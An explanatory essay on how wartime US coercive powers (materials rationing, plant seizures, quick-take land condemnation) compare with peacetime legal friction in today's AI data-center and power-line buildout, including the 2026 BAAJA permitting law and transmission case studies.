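# State coercion and legal friction in wartime and AI-era production ramps

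## What slows or speeds a production ramp

A production ramp is a rapid rise in the output of a good or an industry, along with the construction of the plants and power supply it needs. In the Second World War, governments used coercive powers to seize plants, condemn land, allocate metals, fix prices and conscript people. Peacetime builders instead face legal friction, which is the time, cost and risk that permits, reviews, lawsuits, land rights, local votes and labor or safety rules add to a project. The contrast matters now because technology companies are building AI data centers at a pace with few peacetime parallels, and some forecasters expect AI to direct a far larger industrial buildout later.

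### The wartime ramp, the present one and a forecast

The usual benchmark is the American ramp of 1940 to 1944. The military accepted 6,028 airplanes from factories in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, nearly sixteen times as many, according to the official Army Air Forces tables in *Aircraft and Equipment*. The planes also got bigger, and *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, puts the increase by weight at about 45-fold. Defense spending rose from 1.7% of GDP in fiscal 1940 to about 38% in fiscal 1944, according to the budget table *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt* in the Economic Report of the President. (The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) uses a different measure and puts it above 40% in both 1943 and 1944.) Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts factory construction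 at about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. Construction came before output and began to decline in late 1942, about a year before munitions output peaked.

Private money drives today's ramp. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and puts their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. At that growth rate, spending doubles in about 14 months. The full-year total is a little more than 2% of US output, which is just over $30 trillion, and some of the money goes abroad, so the ramp is still small by wartime standards. But it has begun to strain the companies' finances. Google, Meta and Amazon together had negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in the quarter, according to Financial Times figures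 reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Data centers also need electricity, and a new federal permitting law, known as BAAJA, changes the rules for supplying it. President Trump signed the law on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that regulators will require new data centers to have a plan to pay for the extra demand they create or to build their own power sources. Regional grid operators will also have to coordinate their planning, according to WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*.

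The industrial explosion is a forecast of runaway growth in which AI-directed machines build more machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher presents as a rough research note, sketches three stages. AI first directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the last stage, very small machines do the building. The note's tentative guess is that robot numbers would at first double in about a year, while a new factory today takes one to two years to build. It mentions regulation only in passing, as one of several things that would affect the pace of the first stage.

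### Five inputs

Every ramp needs materials, land, labor, power and permission. War and peace supply them differently.

| Input | In a major war | In peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | The state rations scarce metals and puts military orders first. | Buyers sign contracts and wait in the supplier's queue. |
| Land | The state condemns the site and can settle the price afterwards. | Builders buy or lease from willing owners; some projects, such as power lines, can use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use on payment of compensation. |
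| Labor | The draft fills the army, and deferments from it steer workers toward war plants. | Employers bid for workers with wages, inside labor and safety law. |
| Power | War plants have first call on electricity, and the state pays for new generating stations. | Builders wait for a grid connection or put up their own generators. |
| Permission | The government that wants the plant also gives leave to build it. | Federal, state and local bodies each give leave separately, and opponents can sue. |

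The last row mixes two differences, because comparing 1942 with 2026 means comparing both war with peace and the law of the 1940s with the law of the 2020s. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes US federal agencies study environmental effects before they act, dates from 1969, so an American builder in peacetime 1938 had no such review to wait for either. When Trump signed BAAJA, he cited the Hoover Dam and the Panama Canal as examples of what the country used to build, and neither depended on war powers.

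All five inputs require money. The federal government supplied 97% of the construction money for the synthetic rubber industry and 85% for military explosives, according to figures Gropman quotes from the War Production Board, the agency that ran industrial mobilization from 1942. The government's share matters because it affects schedules.

### The critical path

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that sets its finish date. Shortening any step outside that chain saves no time.

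Suppose a data center needs a permit, which takes 24 months, and a large transformer to step grid voltage down to a level the site can use, which takes 36 months from order to delivery. These numbers are illustrative and leave out installation. If the developer orders the transformer on the day it applies for the permit, the two waits overlap and the site is ready after 36 months. Halving the permit time would not make it ready any sooner. If the developer waits for the permit before ordering, the site takes 60 months, and halving the permit time cuts that to 48.

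In general, with a permit time of $P$ months, a delivery time of $L$ months and an order placed in month $s$, the site is ready after

$$T = \max(P,\; s + L)$$

The law affects the finish date directly when $P$ is the larger term, and indirectly when uncertainty about the permit makes the developer postpone the order, which raises $s$. A developer who waits until month 24 to order can save 12 months if the government halves the permit time, but can save 24 months with no change in the law by ordering on the first day. The developer waits to avoid the risk of owning an expensive transformer for a project that never gets its permit.

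The US government deliberately took on financial risk to expand wartime production. Gropman notes that most of its construction money went into factories that would almost certainly be surplus when the war ended. A private firm would have hesitated to build them or waited for firm orders. Some of the speed that people credit to compulsion may come from a buyer willing to pay for overlap and waste, and a rich enough company can do much of that in peacetime.

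The critical path can also change. If transformer deliveries in the example fall from 36 months to 12, the overlapping schedule finishes in month 24 and the permit sets the date. Each month cut from the permit process then brings completion forward by a month, until the permit also takes 12 months. Legal friction could therefore matter more in an industrial explosion than it does today, because the faster machines make machines, the more likely it is that the slowest remaining step is a legal one. For the same reason, one cannot judge the importance of law from the length of a permit process alone.

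The longest delays in past ramps came from unexpected sources, such as long production cycles and the need to build up management. Some items for the Army Air Forces had a production cycle of two years, so planners had to estimate their needs far in advance. Management was another bottleneck, and governments can't create experienced plant managers by seizure or rationing. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* cites a study that named the time needed to build up their management as one of the main limits on how fast they could expand.

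The same caution applies to current delays. Microsoft recently cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because, as Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A late data center might be waiting for a permit, a transformer or a crew of electricians, and we can't tell which from the delay alone.

### Three claims about law and speed

Comparisons between the 1940s and the present often treat three independent claims as one: that wartime states had powers that peacetime states lack, that those powers made production ramp up quickly, and that today's law would prevent a repeat.

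Wartime states generally had extra powers. The US government halted car production, rationed tires and gasoline, and drafted about 10 million men. But these powers had gaps. Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 and again in 1945 for a national service law to direct civilian labor, and Congress never passed one. When the War Manpower Commission listed occupations that should no longer earn a deferment, local draft boards refused to comply. The US did not create the Office of War Mobilization, which had authority over all the competing agencies, until May 1943, nearly four years after the first mobilization board and a few months before output peaked. Peacetime governments also keep some powers to compel, such as eminent domain and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president put defense orders first and fund industrial capacity.

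It is much harder to tell whether the powers caused the speed, and the timing gives some reason for doubt. Monthly aircraft deliveries rose more than eightfold between January 1940 and November 1941, from 255 to 2,128, doubling about every seven months. The United States was not yet at war, and the War Production Board did not yet exist. Deliveries then rose a little over fourfold to their peak of 9,086 in March 1944. The early growth is less impressive than it looks, because it started from almost nothing and because nearly half of the planes delivered in November 1941 were trainers, against a tenth in March 1944. Washington also had some control over priorities by 1941. Still, a large part of the ramp happened under fairly light compulsion, driven by foreign orders and federal money.

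Gropman goes further and denies that there was any production miracle. He points out that industrial output grew 25% from 1941 to 1945, compared with 53% in peacetime from 1921 to 1925. Those dates favor the 1920s, because 1921 was a slump and 1941 came after a surge. When he ends the comparison at the wartime peak, the war years show slightly more growth, at 45% from 1941 to 1944 against 38% from 1921 to 1924. His underlying point still holds, because much of the new labor came from the unemployed, whom no one had to conscript. Their number fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to fewer than 700,000 by 1944. The extent to which existing industry switched to munitions was exceptional, and he attributes that to conversion and government funding.

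The case for compulsion is strongest in converting civilian firms to war production. In 1940 and well into 1941, according to *The Production Record*, many small firms that could have made aircraft parts preferred their civilian customers, and aircraft companies struggled to find subcontractors as long as car production continued. Material shortages had begun to change their minds by Pearl Harbor, and government cuts to civilian production then left the smaller firms no choice. Subcontractors went on to produce about 30% of airframe weight.

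The same chapter ranks new production techniques above every other factor in the aircraft record, but its numbers do not clearly support that ranking. Output by weight rose about 45-fold and the workforce perhaps 16-fold, so output per worker rose roughly 2.8 times. On a simple accounting, extra workers therefore contributed more than better methods. A likely defense of the ranking is that the two cannot be separated, since the assembly line let factories use large numbers of unskilled people whom they could never have trained as 1939-style machinists in time.

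*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) provides better evidence on cause, using archival records of wartime aircraft production that Ilzetzki digitized. The military may have sent its orders to plants that were already improving, and his 2023 working paper found signs of this. He therefore used shifts in military strategy, which raised demand for some types of aircraft relative to others for reasons unrelated to how well a given plant was doing. Higher demand raised productivity, mostly in plants already short of capacity, which responded by improving their methods, outsourcing work and fighting absenteeism. This supports the view that big, urgent orders speed up production, but it does not test the controls themselves, because every plant in the sample operated under them. My tentative reading is that demand, money and idle workers seem to explain most of the expansion, and compulsion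 seems to have mattered most for pulling firms away from civilian work once the slack had gone.

Whether today's law would prevent a repeat depends on whether one means the law before or after BAAJA. The act adjusts reviews under NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, shortens the time for environmental challenges, limits who can sue and reduces the power of courts to block construction, so estimates of delay made before December 2026 describe rules that Congress has since changed. The administration argued that legal friction had been holding back a great deal of investment. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of over a trillion dollars of projects with funding lined up that were "just sitting there" for want of permits, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, and another official put the stalled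 investment at $1.5 trillion. Both officials were promoting the bill. Even if the totals are right, they measure how much money is waiting for permits, not how much sooner the projects would finish without that wait, since some would still have to wait for transformers.

The 84% rise in spending by the four technology companies took place entirely under the old rules. Those rules evidently did not prevent it, but they could still have caused delays. Much of the money bought chips, which a company can buy without the environmental review needed for a transmission line across federal land. The spending totals are therefore weak evidence of how fast the power supply could have grown.

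## How wartime governments controlled materials, prices and factories

The American production ramp relied on idle workers and machines for its first two years, but these ran out between the spring and fall of 1942. After that, more steel for ships meant less for tanks, and the government had to decide how to divide it. It tried three systems in turn: priority ratings, a ration for each factory, and the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed three metals in bulk. Many historians have credited the plan with the wartime production record, but the monthly figures give that view little support.

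### Priority ratings and why they inflated

A government agency rated each contract by its importance to the war, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains how the ratings lost their meaning. Officials gave out the top rating, A-1, freely because they risked blame if a contract with a lower rating ran late. Prime contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and tended to rate them all A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later it added higher ones, up to AAA.

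Stricter officials would have helped only in part, because a rating did not specify a quantity. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of plate in a month and holds top-rated orders for 160. The ratings do not determine which 60 tons to leave out. Among orders with equal ratings, the earliest took priority, which favored buyers who could plan far ahead. *War Production in 1944*, an official account by the War Production Board, gives tires as an example. The Army could predict its replacement needs from actuarial tables and order early, while a truck maker that had just won an Army contract went to the back of the queue even though its order was equally urgent.

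The orders also exceeded what the country could make. The Board totaled the services' programs for 1942 at about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of $40 billion, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the official history that the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946. Industry produced 10% more than the capacity estimate but still fell far short of the programs. That summer and fall, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials did not arrive. Some of the demand was premature, and certain shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

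The remedy was for the government to order less. The Army cut its supply program for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered. The services fought the cuts hard, but the government could make them without any power over private firms because it only had to be willing to reduce its own orders.

The Board meanwhile tried to allocate materials by quantity instead of by ranking. Under the Production Requirements Plan, manufacturers reported their contracts and inventories, and the Board decided how much material each plant could buy. The office responsible was too small and too new to make thousands of such detailed decisions. Time magazine wrote that the plan had strangled in its own red tape. *Full Tide of War* is more favorable, because the reports exposed large excess inventories.

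### One allocation under the Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who became a vice chairman of the Board in September 1942, built the Controlled Materials Plan from several proposals, including the British system for steel. The Board announced it on 2 November 1942, started it in part on 1 April 1943 and brought it fully into force on 1 July. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Eberstadt's planners expected an agency with less steel would have to cut its programs, and would then need fewer workers and fewer of the parts the plan did not ration.

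The Board divided the metal among "claimant agencies", at first seven, including the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. For the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, and the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. According to the table in Landon-Lane and Rockoff, it allotted 16.7 million (their text gives 16.9 million), which was about 85% of the requests and about 9% more than the expected supply.

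A hypothetical tank program shows how such an allotment reached a plant. The tank maker first drew up a bill of materials. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) required it to count the steel as shipped from the mill, including what would become scrap, and to report the lead time from delivery of the steel to acceptance of the finished product. Suppose each tank needs 30 tons of steel and has a lead time of four months.

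1. The War Department wants 1,000 tanks and asks the Board for 30,000 tons.
2. The program takes the average cut and gets 25,500 tons, enough for 850 tanks. The department can accept that or take steel from another of its own programs.
3. The department passes the 25,500 tons to the tank maker with an allotment number, which works as a ration ticket.
4. The tank maker keeps 17,000 tons for hulls and turrets and passes 8,500 tons, with the number, to its subcontractors.
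5. All of these firms quote the number when they order steel, and the mills fill the orders. Steel shipped between October and December becomes tanks between February and April.

Makers of common parts used in many industries, such as bolts and electric motors, got their metal directly from the Board rather than through this chain. Cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

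The Board promised more steel than it expected to have because some of each allotment went unused, for example when a plant was short of workers or the Army changed its program. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 15.9 million of their 16.7 million tons of carbon steel. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that steel was no longer very scarce, since firms would not have let valuable allotments go unused.

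They also point out that the plan was a retreat from central planning. The Production Requirements Plan had covered a long list of materials and had Washington make the decisions. The new plan covered three materials and let agencies and contractors divide up their own shares. It still generated a lot of paperwork. In late 1943, 85% of the applications for steel accounted for only 10% of the steel requested, and the Board later cut the number of applications from 210,000 a year to 120,000. Giving priority users their metal left less for everyone else. In 1944 the military agencies received about 55% of the carbon steel and 78% of the aluminum, while the office for civilian requirements got less than 1.5% of the carbon steel.

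The legal basis was the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the president allocate any scarce material or facility "upon such conditions and to such extent as he shall deem necessary". That wording left courts little to review. An agency that disliked its share of a material could appeal, but for most materials outside the plan the appeal went to higher committees of the same Board. Legal friction was low largely because the same body made the decisions and heard the appeals.

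### Bans, price ceilings and public money

The government also freed resources by stopping other work. Civilian car production ended in February 1942, after the industry had made more than three million cars the year before. In April the Board's Order L-41 required its permission to start any construction except small jobs and certain exempt projects. The threshold was $500 for housing and $5,000 for most commercial and industrial work. Builders without a war purpose therefore faced far stricter permitting in 1942 than any American builder faces today. War plants went up quickly partly because the government had refused cement, steel and crews to nearly everyone else.

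Price controls and rationing went together. Scarce steel would normally rise in price until some buyers gave up, so once the government fixed the price, it needed another way to decide who went without. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 gave the Office of Price Administration a firm legal basis. The government bulletin Victory (1942) listed the price ceilings that officials were tightening or adjusting in early February, on goods from iron and steel products to old rags and second-hand cloth bags. In April the agency froze most other prices at the highest level each seller had charged in March. In October the government began to tighten control of farm prices and wages, which the freeze had largely left out, and in April 1943 Roosevelt ordered officials to hold the line on prices and wages.

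Measured inflation slowed from about 11% in 1942 to 6% in 1943 and under 2% in 1944. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, which missed much of the black market and some of the decline in quality. The ceilings also hindered production at times. When German submarines forced oil off tankers and onto more expensive land routes, the Petroleum Coordinator complained that the price agency was too slow to approve increases that would cover the cost. An official has to revise a fixed price whenever costs change, which adds a delay that an ordinary market doesn't have.

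Public money did more than either bans or price ceilings to get new factories built. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal company set up in August 1940, paid for plants and machinery, kept the ownership, and leased them to private operators, often with an option to buy after the war. It financed more than 2,000 projects. That left the operator with little of the risk of owning a surplus plant after the war. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the example of Alcoa, the dominant aluminum producer, which critics accused of expanding too slowly before 1941. Once it could get Defense Plant Corporation contracts it built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. The government compelled nobody in that case. (It could also condemn land for the sites.)

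### Plant seizures

The Selective Service Act of 1940, best known for the draft, let the president place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over the plants of those that refused. Very few firms refused, but the government still seized roughly sixty plants, mines, railroads and other businesses during the war, mostly because of labor disputes.

Labor disputes were the main cause of plant seizures because the government had no milder way to enforce a settlement. After Pearl Harbor, union and business leaders agreed to avoid strikes and lockouts and to send their disputes to the National War Labor Board. The board could issue orders but not enforce them. If a company rejected the terms, or workers struck anyway, the president could let the stoppage continue or take the plant. Roosevelt at first relied on broad claims of presidential power, as when the Army took over the North American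 Aviation factory in California during a strike in June 1941. In June 1943, after a series of coal strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over his veto. The act explicitly authorized seizure where a labor dispute interrupted war production, and made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized plant.

A seizure usually changed little on the factory floor. An officer took formal charge, the existing managers went on running the plant, and the government enforced the disputed terms until the two sides settled. A few seizures were responses to poor performance, as when the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because it was failing to deliver aircraft. But the typical seizure protected existing output and added no new capacity.

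The case of Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company, tested how far the power went. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to carry out a Labor Board order that would have required union members to stay in the union for the life of the contract. In April 1944 two soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government soon gave the property back, but the dispute went on, and in December the Army seized company facilities in seven cities. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the 1943 law covered producers of goods and that a retailer was not one. The Army kept the stores while the government appealed, an appeals court reversed the ruling in June, and the Army left in October before the Supreme Court could decide. A wartime company could therefore sue and win in the first court, and still not get its property back until the war was over. (The Supreme Court was much less accommodating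 in 1952, when President Truman seized the steel mills.)

Officials had a separate power to requisition materials and idle equipment. They used it 53 times in 1944, 7 times by the Board and 46 by other agencies. This count probably understates the power's influence, because in several cases, including kapok and crawler tractors, the owners negotiated with the Board and sold voluntarily, knowing that it could take the goods if they refused.

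### Whether the controls caused the speed

The journalist Eliot Janeway made the classic case for the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951, pointing out that munitions output almost doubled between 1942 and 1943, the year the plan arrived. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested this argument with monthly data and found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel the following March, so the government was close to having enough metal by the time it had a good system for rationing it.

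They also used statistical tests to find the months when the trend in munitions output changed. In most categories growth sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition growth sped up again in February 1943, but before the plan took effect. A separate regression, covering the months from January 1942 to each category's peak, related output growth to unemployment and to whether the plan was in force. The plan's effect was usually positive but statistically insignificant in every category. The estimates are imprecise, so they can't rule out a modest benefit.

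The evidence from individual industries is slightly more favorable to the plan. Labor productivity in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose about 12% between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this as the most the plan could have contributed, and think its actual contribution was much smaller because long runs of identical ships explain most of the gain. Aircraft productivity also kept rising after July 1943, but it is hard to credit the plan for that. The office that allocated aluminum to aircraft plants apparently overstated its needs for the first two quarters and avoided the cuts the plan was supposed to impose.

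Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the Controlled Materials Plan's benefits began when the Board announced it in November 1942. The Board had little credibility by then, and the prospect of rationing would have encouraged firms to hoard steel. Their argument seems right for the plan, but it does not apply to the older controls. Output accelerated in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. The same month brought the War Production Board and much larger military budgets, and the ban on car production followed within weeks. A test based on timing cannot separate these causes, because they arrived almost together.

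Differences between products suggest that construction time also mattered. Combat and motor vehicles show no acceleration in January 1942, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that this is because the Army could buy trucks straight from civilian production lines. Most other weapons needed new or converted factories. If building those factories was the bottleneck, munitions would have arrived late and then in large quantities under any system of allocation.

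One explanation, which its proponents call tentative, is that wartime mobilization worked like a gold rush. The government offered good prices and carried the risk, and firms and workers rushed in. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942. Charlestown, Indiana, grew from 800 people to 15,000 after DuPont began work on a powder plant there.

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) also gives business the leading role, through William Knudsen of General Motors and the builder Henry Kaiser. *People, ideas, machines X* (Cummings 2025), notes by a former adviser to the British prime minister, reports that many people involved in the Trump administration's efforts to remake the federal government had read Herman's book. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) instead emphasizes public money and authority, including government ownership of new plants, military supervision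 and price regulation. Wilson argues that business leaders ran a publicity campaign to credit free enterprise with the results.

The two accounts disagree more about who deserves the credit than about what happened. Managers such as Knudsen knew how to organize mass production, and the government paid for the plants and guaranteed the sales. Even the outsiders who fit Herman's story needed public finance. Richard Reynolds, for example, entered aluminum refining with a federal loan. On speed, Wilson is more convincing about the role of money, and Herman's emphasis on voluntary cooperation fits the period before 1942 fairly well. Neither account shows that compulsion made the factories go up faster.

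The economic historian Robert Higgs doubts wartime GDP figures because the government was the only buyer of most munitions and controlled many other prices, so the figures add up goods at prices that no market set. This is a serious objection to claims of wartime prosperity, but it matters less for the production record, since a count of airplanes does not depend on their price. The economist Simon Kuznets judged during the war that munitions plants in early 1943 were only about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime industries. His adjusted series still shows war output rising by a factor of 1.68 between 1942 and 1943, compared with 1.78 in the War Production Board's figures.

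Alexander Field's *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) disputes that the war made American industry more productive. Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as firms switched to unfamiliar products, hoarded materials and waited for parts. This is compatible with Ilzetzki's finding that higher demand raised productivity in aircraft plants, because Ilzetzki compared production lines that were already making aircraft, while Field's totals include the productivity lost as whole industries changed what they made. Much of that loss came in 1942, when rated orders exceeded what factories could deliver, so the priority system, the first and most widely used of the controls, probably slowed some of the production it was meant to speed up.

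## Taking land for factories and power lines

Wartime controls on materials have a mixed record, but the federal power to take land clearly saved time by giving builders a site within weeks, even when owners objected to the price. American governments still hold much of this power in peacetime. State law now limits its use for private factories, and until December 2026 the federal government had no workable way to use it for private power lines that cross several states.

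### Title first, price later

The Fifth Amendment limits eminent domain to public uses and requires "just compensation", which courts usually take to mean market value. In an ordinary condemnation, the government sues, a court or jury sets the price, and the government gets the land when it pays, so a dispute over price can delay the project.

A "quick take" lets the government start building before the price of the land is settled. Under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, a federal agency files a declaration in court and deposits its own estimate of the land's value. Title passes at that moment, and a judge sets the date by which the occupants must leave. The trial over price comes later. Suppose the government deposits $5,000 for a farm, and two years later a jury decides the farm was worth $8,000. The owner can draw the $5,000 early and then receives the other $3,000 with interest,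 which comes to $360 at the act's original rate of 6%.

The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the military take possession of land as soon as it filed a condemnation suit, before depositing any money. Owners could still fight over the price, but judges gave them almost no room to argue that the Army didn't need the land. In January 1943 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* that owners could not claim any rise in value that the government's project had caused.

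The 1931 act is still in force. The government used it after 2006 to take land for a fence along the Mexican border, and dozens of the disputes over the price of that land were still open ten years later.

### Oak Ridge and Hanford

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, needed large, isolated sites quickly. Its director, General Leslie Groves, approved a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in September 1942, and the government filed its declaration of taking in early October. The site eventually covered about 59,000 acres, where some 3,000 people had lived. Some families had six weeks to leave and others only about two, and many moved before they were paid. Construction of the first reactor began in February 1943, and it started up that November, thirteen months after the taking.

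The Hanford site in Washington state covered about 670 square miles (430,000 acres), including public land and a buffer zone where the Army leased some of the land. The Army chose the site in January 1943, received authority to acquire it in February and began notifying residents in March. About 1,500 people had to leave the farm towns of Hanford and White Bluffs and the surrounding area, many with about 30 days' notice. The Wanapum, a Native American people, lost access to places where they fished and spent the winter. The first large reactor started up in September 1944, about nineteen months after the Army received authority to acquire the land.

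Disputes over compensation continued after the evictions. Tennessee owners complained that the appraisers had undervalued their farms, and a House subcommittee held hearings in 1943 that changed little. At Hanford, many owners refused the Army's offers and went to court, where juries often awarded them more. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge, then settled many cases out of court because the project had less time to spare than money. The trials couldn't stop construction, but they drew attention to a secret site and took up officers' time.

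Groves's team also didn't need to assemble long new power corridors in the middle of the war, a land problem that is now common. It chose Oak Ridge and Hanford partly because they were close to large federal power supplies. Oak Ridge was near the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) dams, and Hanford was near the line between the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams. The government had taken land for these in the 1930s, and some Oak Ridge families had already lost a farm to a TVA dam.

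### Buying land in peacetime

A private developer normally has to buy from willing sellers, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of sellers. If a project needs all of $n$ parcels, and each owner agrees with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance of getting every parcel is

$$p^{\,n}$$

If each owner independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to a deal, a developer can assemble a 10-parcel site about 90% of the time, but a power line route across 500 parcels less than 1% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since a developer can raise its offer or route the line around an owner who refuses. But it also omits the bargaining power of the last owner on a nearly complete route, who knows that refusing would waste everything the developer has spent and can hold out for far more than the land is worth.

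A developer that needs a single site has good ways around holdouts. It can buy options, which give it the right to purchase land later at a fixed price, and exercise them only once they cover enough land. It can hide its identity behind shell companies, as Walt Disney's company did to assemble about 27,000 acres in Florida in the 1960s. It can also negotiate for several sites at once and drop any that become too expensive.

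Cities have sometimes condemned land for private factories. In 1981, Detroit used a new state quick-take law to clear about 465 acres of a neighborhood called Poletown for a General Motors plant. Michigan's supreme court approved the taking but reversed its position in 2004. A year later, in *Kelo v. New London*, the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Connecticut city could condemn homes for a private redevelopment plan, because economic development counted as a public use. The ruling was very unpopular, and more than forty states passed laws to restrict such takings. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that many of these laws do little, because they still allow condemnation of "blighted" areas and define blight loosely.

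The village of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, assembled land for a factory planned by the electronics maker Foxconn, mostly by paying well above farmland prices. In 2018 it also declared about 2,800 acres blighted, which allowed it to condemn property whose owners refused to sell. Foxconn built far less than it had promised, and Microsoft later bought land there for one of its largest AI data centers. Microsoft could buy a large site from a few sellers partly because a local government had already dealt with the many original owners.

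### Gas pipelines and power lines

The state limits that followed *Kelo* have little effect on pipelines and power lines, because most of those laws treat them as ordinary public uses. Which government can authorize the taking matters more.

A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline applies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the federal agency that regulates interstate gas and electricity. If FERC grants a certificate, the company can build along the approved route and, under a 1947 amendment to the Natural Gas Act, condemn land from owners who won't sell. The company can't file a declaration of taking, which only the federal government can do, but courts have often given certificate holders early possession by injunction.

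A state can still obstruct a company that has this power. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the PennEast pipeline company could use its certificate to condemn land owned by New Jersey. PennEast abandoned the project a few months later, still without the state's certification under the Clean Water Act. Fisher (2026), in *America's Private Sector Is Ready to Build*, calls such certification a "de facto veto" for governors. BAAJA limits the certification to questions of water quality.

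The Federal Power Act of 1935 left the location of power lines to the states, which made sense when local utilities built most lines inside one state, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Seeking a Balanced Approach* explains. A line across four states therefore needs four approvals, and usually a separate right to condemn land in each. *Clearing the Path for Power* (2025), from Americans for Clean Energy Grid, which advocates more transmission, points out that states typically count only the benefits to their own residents. A state in the middle of the route has to host the towers but may get little of the power, so its regulators can refuse a line that would be worthwhile for the region.

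### Grain Belt Express and SunZia

Grain Belt Express is the clearest example of this problem. It was planned as a line of about 800 miles to carry wind power from Kansas across Missouri and Illinois to Indiana.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Clean Line Energy Partners proposes the line. |
| 2013 | Indiana and Kansas regulators approve it. |
| July 2015 | Missouri regulators refuse. |
| November 2015 | Illinois regulators approve. |
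| August 2017 | Missouri regulators refuse again, citing a court ruling that seemed to require each county's consent first. |
| March 2018 | An Illinois appeals court overturns that state's approval. |
| July 2018 | Missouri's supreme court overturns the 2017 refusal. |
| March 2019 | Missouri regulators approve, and the developer can condemn land there. |
| March 2023 | Illinois regulators approve again, after a change in state law. |
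| August 2024 | An Illinois appeals court overturns the second approval, finding that the developer had not shown it could finance the line. |
| July 2025 | The US Energy Department cancels a conditional loan guarantee of $4.9 billion. |

The Missouri dispute alone took almost four years from the first refusal to approval, and during that time another state's approval fell through. But the last two setbacks were financial. An 800-mile line needs customers willing to sign long contracts, and they are hard to find while it is unclear whether the line can legally be built. Legal and financial delays prolonged each other, so no one can say how much sooner the line would have been ready with a single federal permit.

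The SunZia transmission line carries wind power about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that the line went through nearly two decades of permitting and legal challenges, and that Senator Martin Heinrich, one of BAAJA's sponsors, used it to argue for permitting reform.

The developers applied in September 2008 to build the line across federal land. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages that land, finished its main study in June 2013, but the Defense Department objected that the line would interfere with a missile range. The two sides agreed to bury some sections, and the bureau approved the route in January 2015. Arizona regulators approved it in February 2016, but New Mexico's rejected an incomplete application in 2018. Both states had approved a revised plan by late 2022, the bureau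 approved the changes in May 2023, and construction began that September. Two tribes and two conservation groups sued in January 2024, but construction continued, and the line was fully in service in 2026.

The developers spent fifteen years getting from application to construction and less than three years building. One state's reluctance explains only part of the wait. Federal agencies took more than six of those years, and one agency was objecting to a route while another was studying it. Letting FERC overrule states would not have shortened that part of the wait.

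### The federal backstop

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress let the federal government bypass states to approve some power lines. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, the Energy Department could designate a "national interest" corridor, and if a state stalled a line there, FERC could issue a federal permit. The permit overrode state limits and gave the developer the power of eminent domain.

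Two court rulings made this "backstop" nearly useless. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the law applied when a state withheld a decision for more than a year but not when it rejected a line, so a state could defeat the backstop with a prompt rejection. In 2011 another appeals court cancelled the only two corridors because the department had not properly consulted the states or studied the environmental effects.

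Congress fixed the first problem in the 2021 infrastructure law, which let FERC act after a refusal as well as a delay. Some doubted the change would help. S&P Global's *Infrastructure bill aims to solve piece of US transmission puzzle* quoted Tony Clark, a former FERC member, who predicted "a nightmare scenario for FERC" as opponents brought their fights to Washington.

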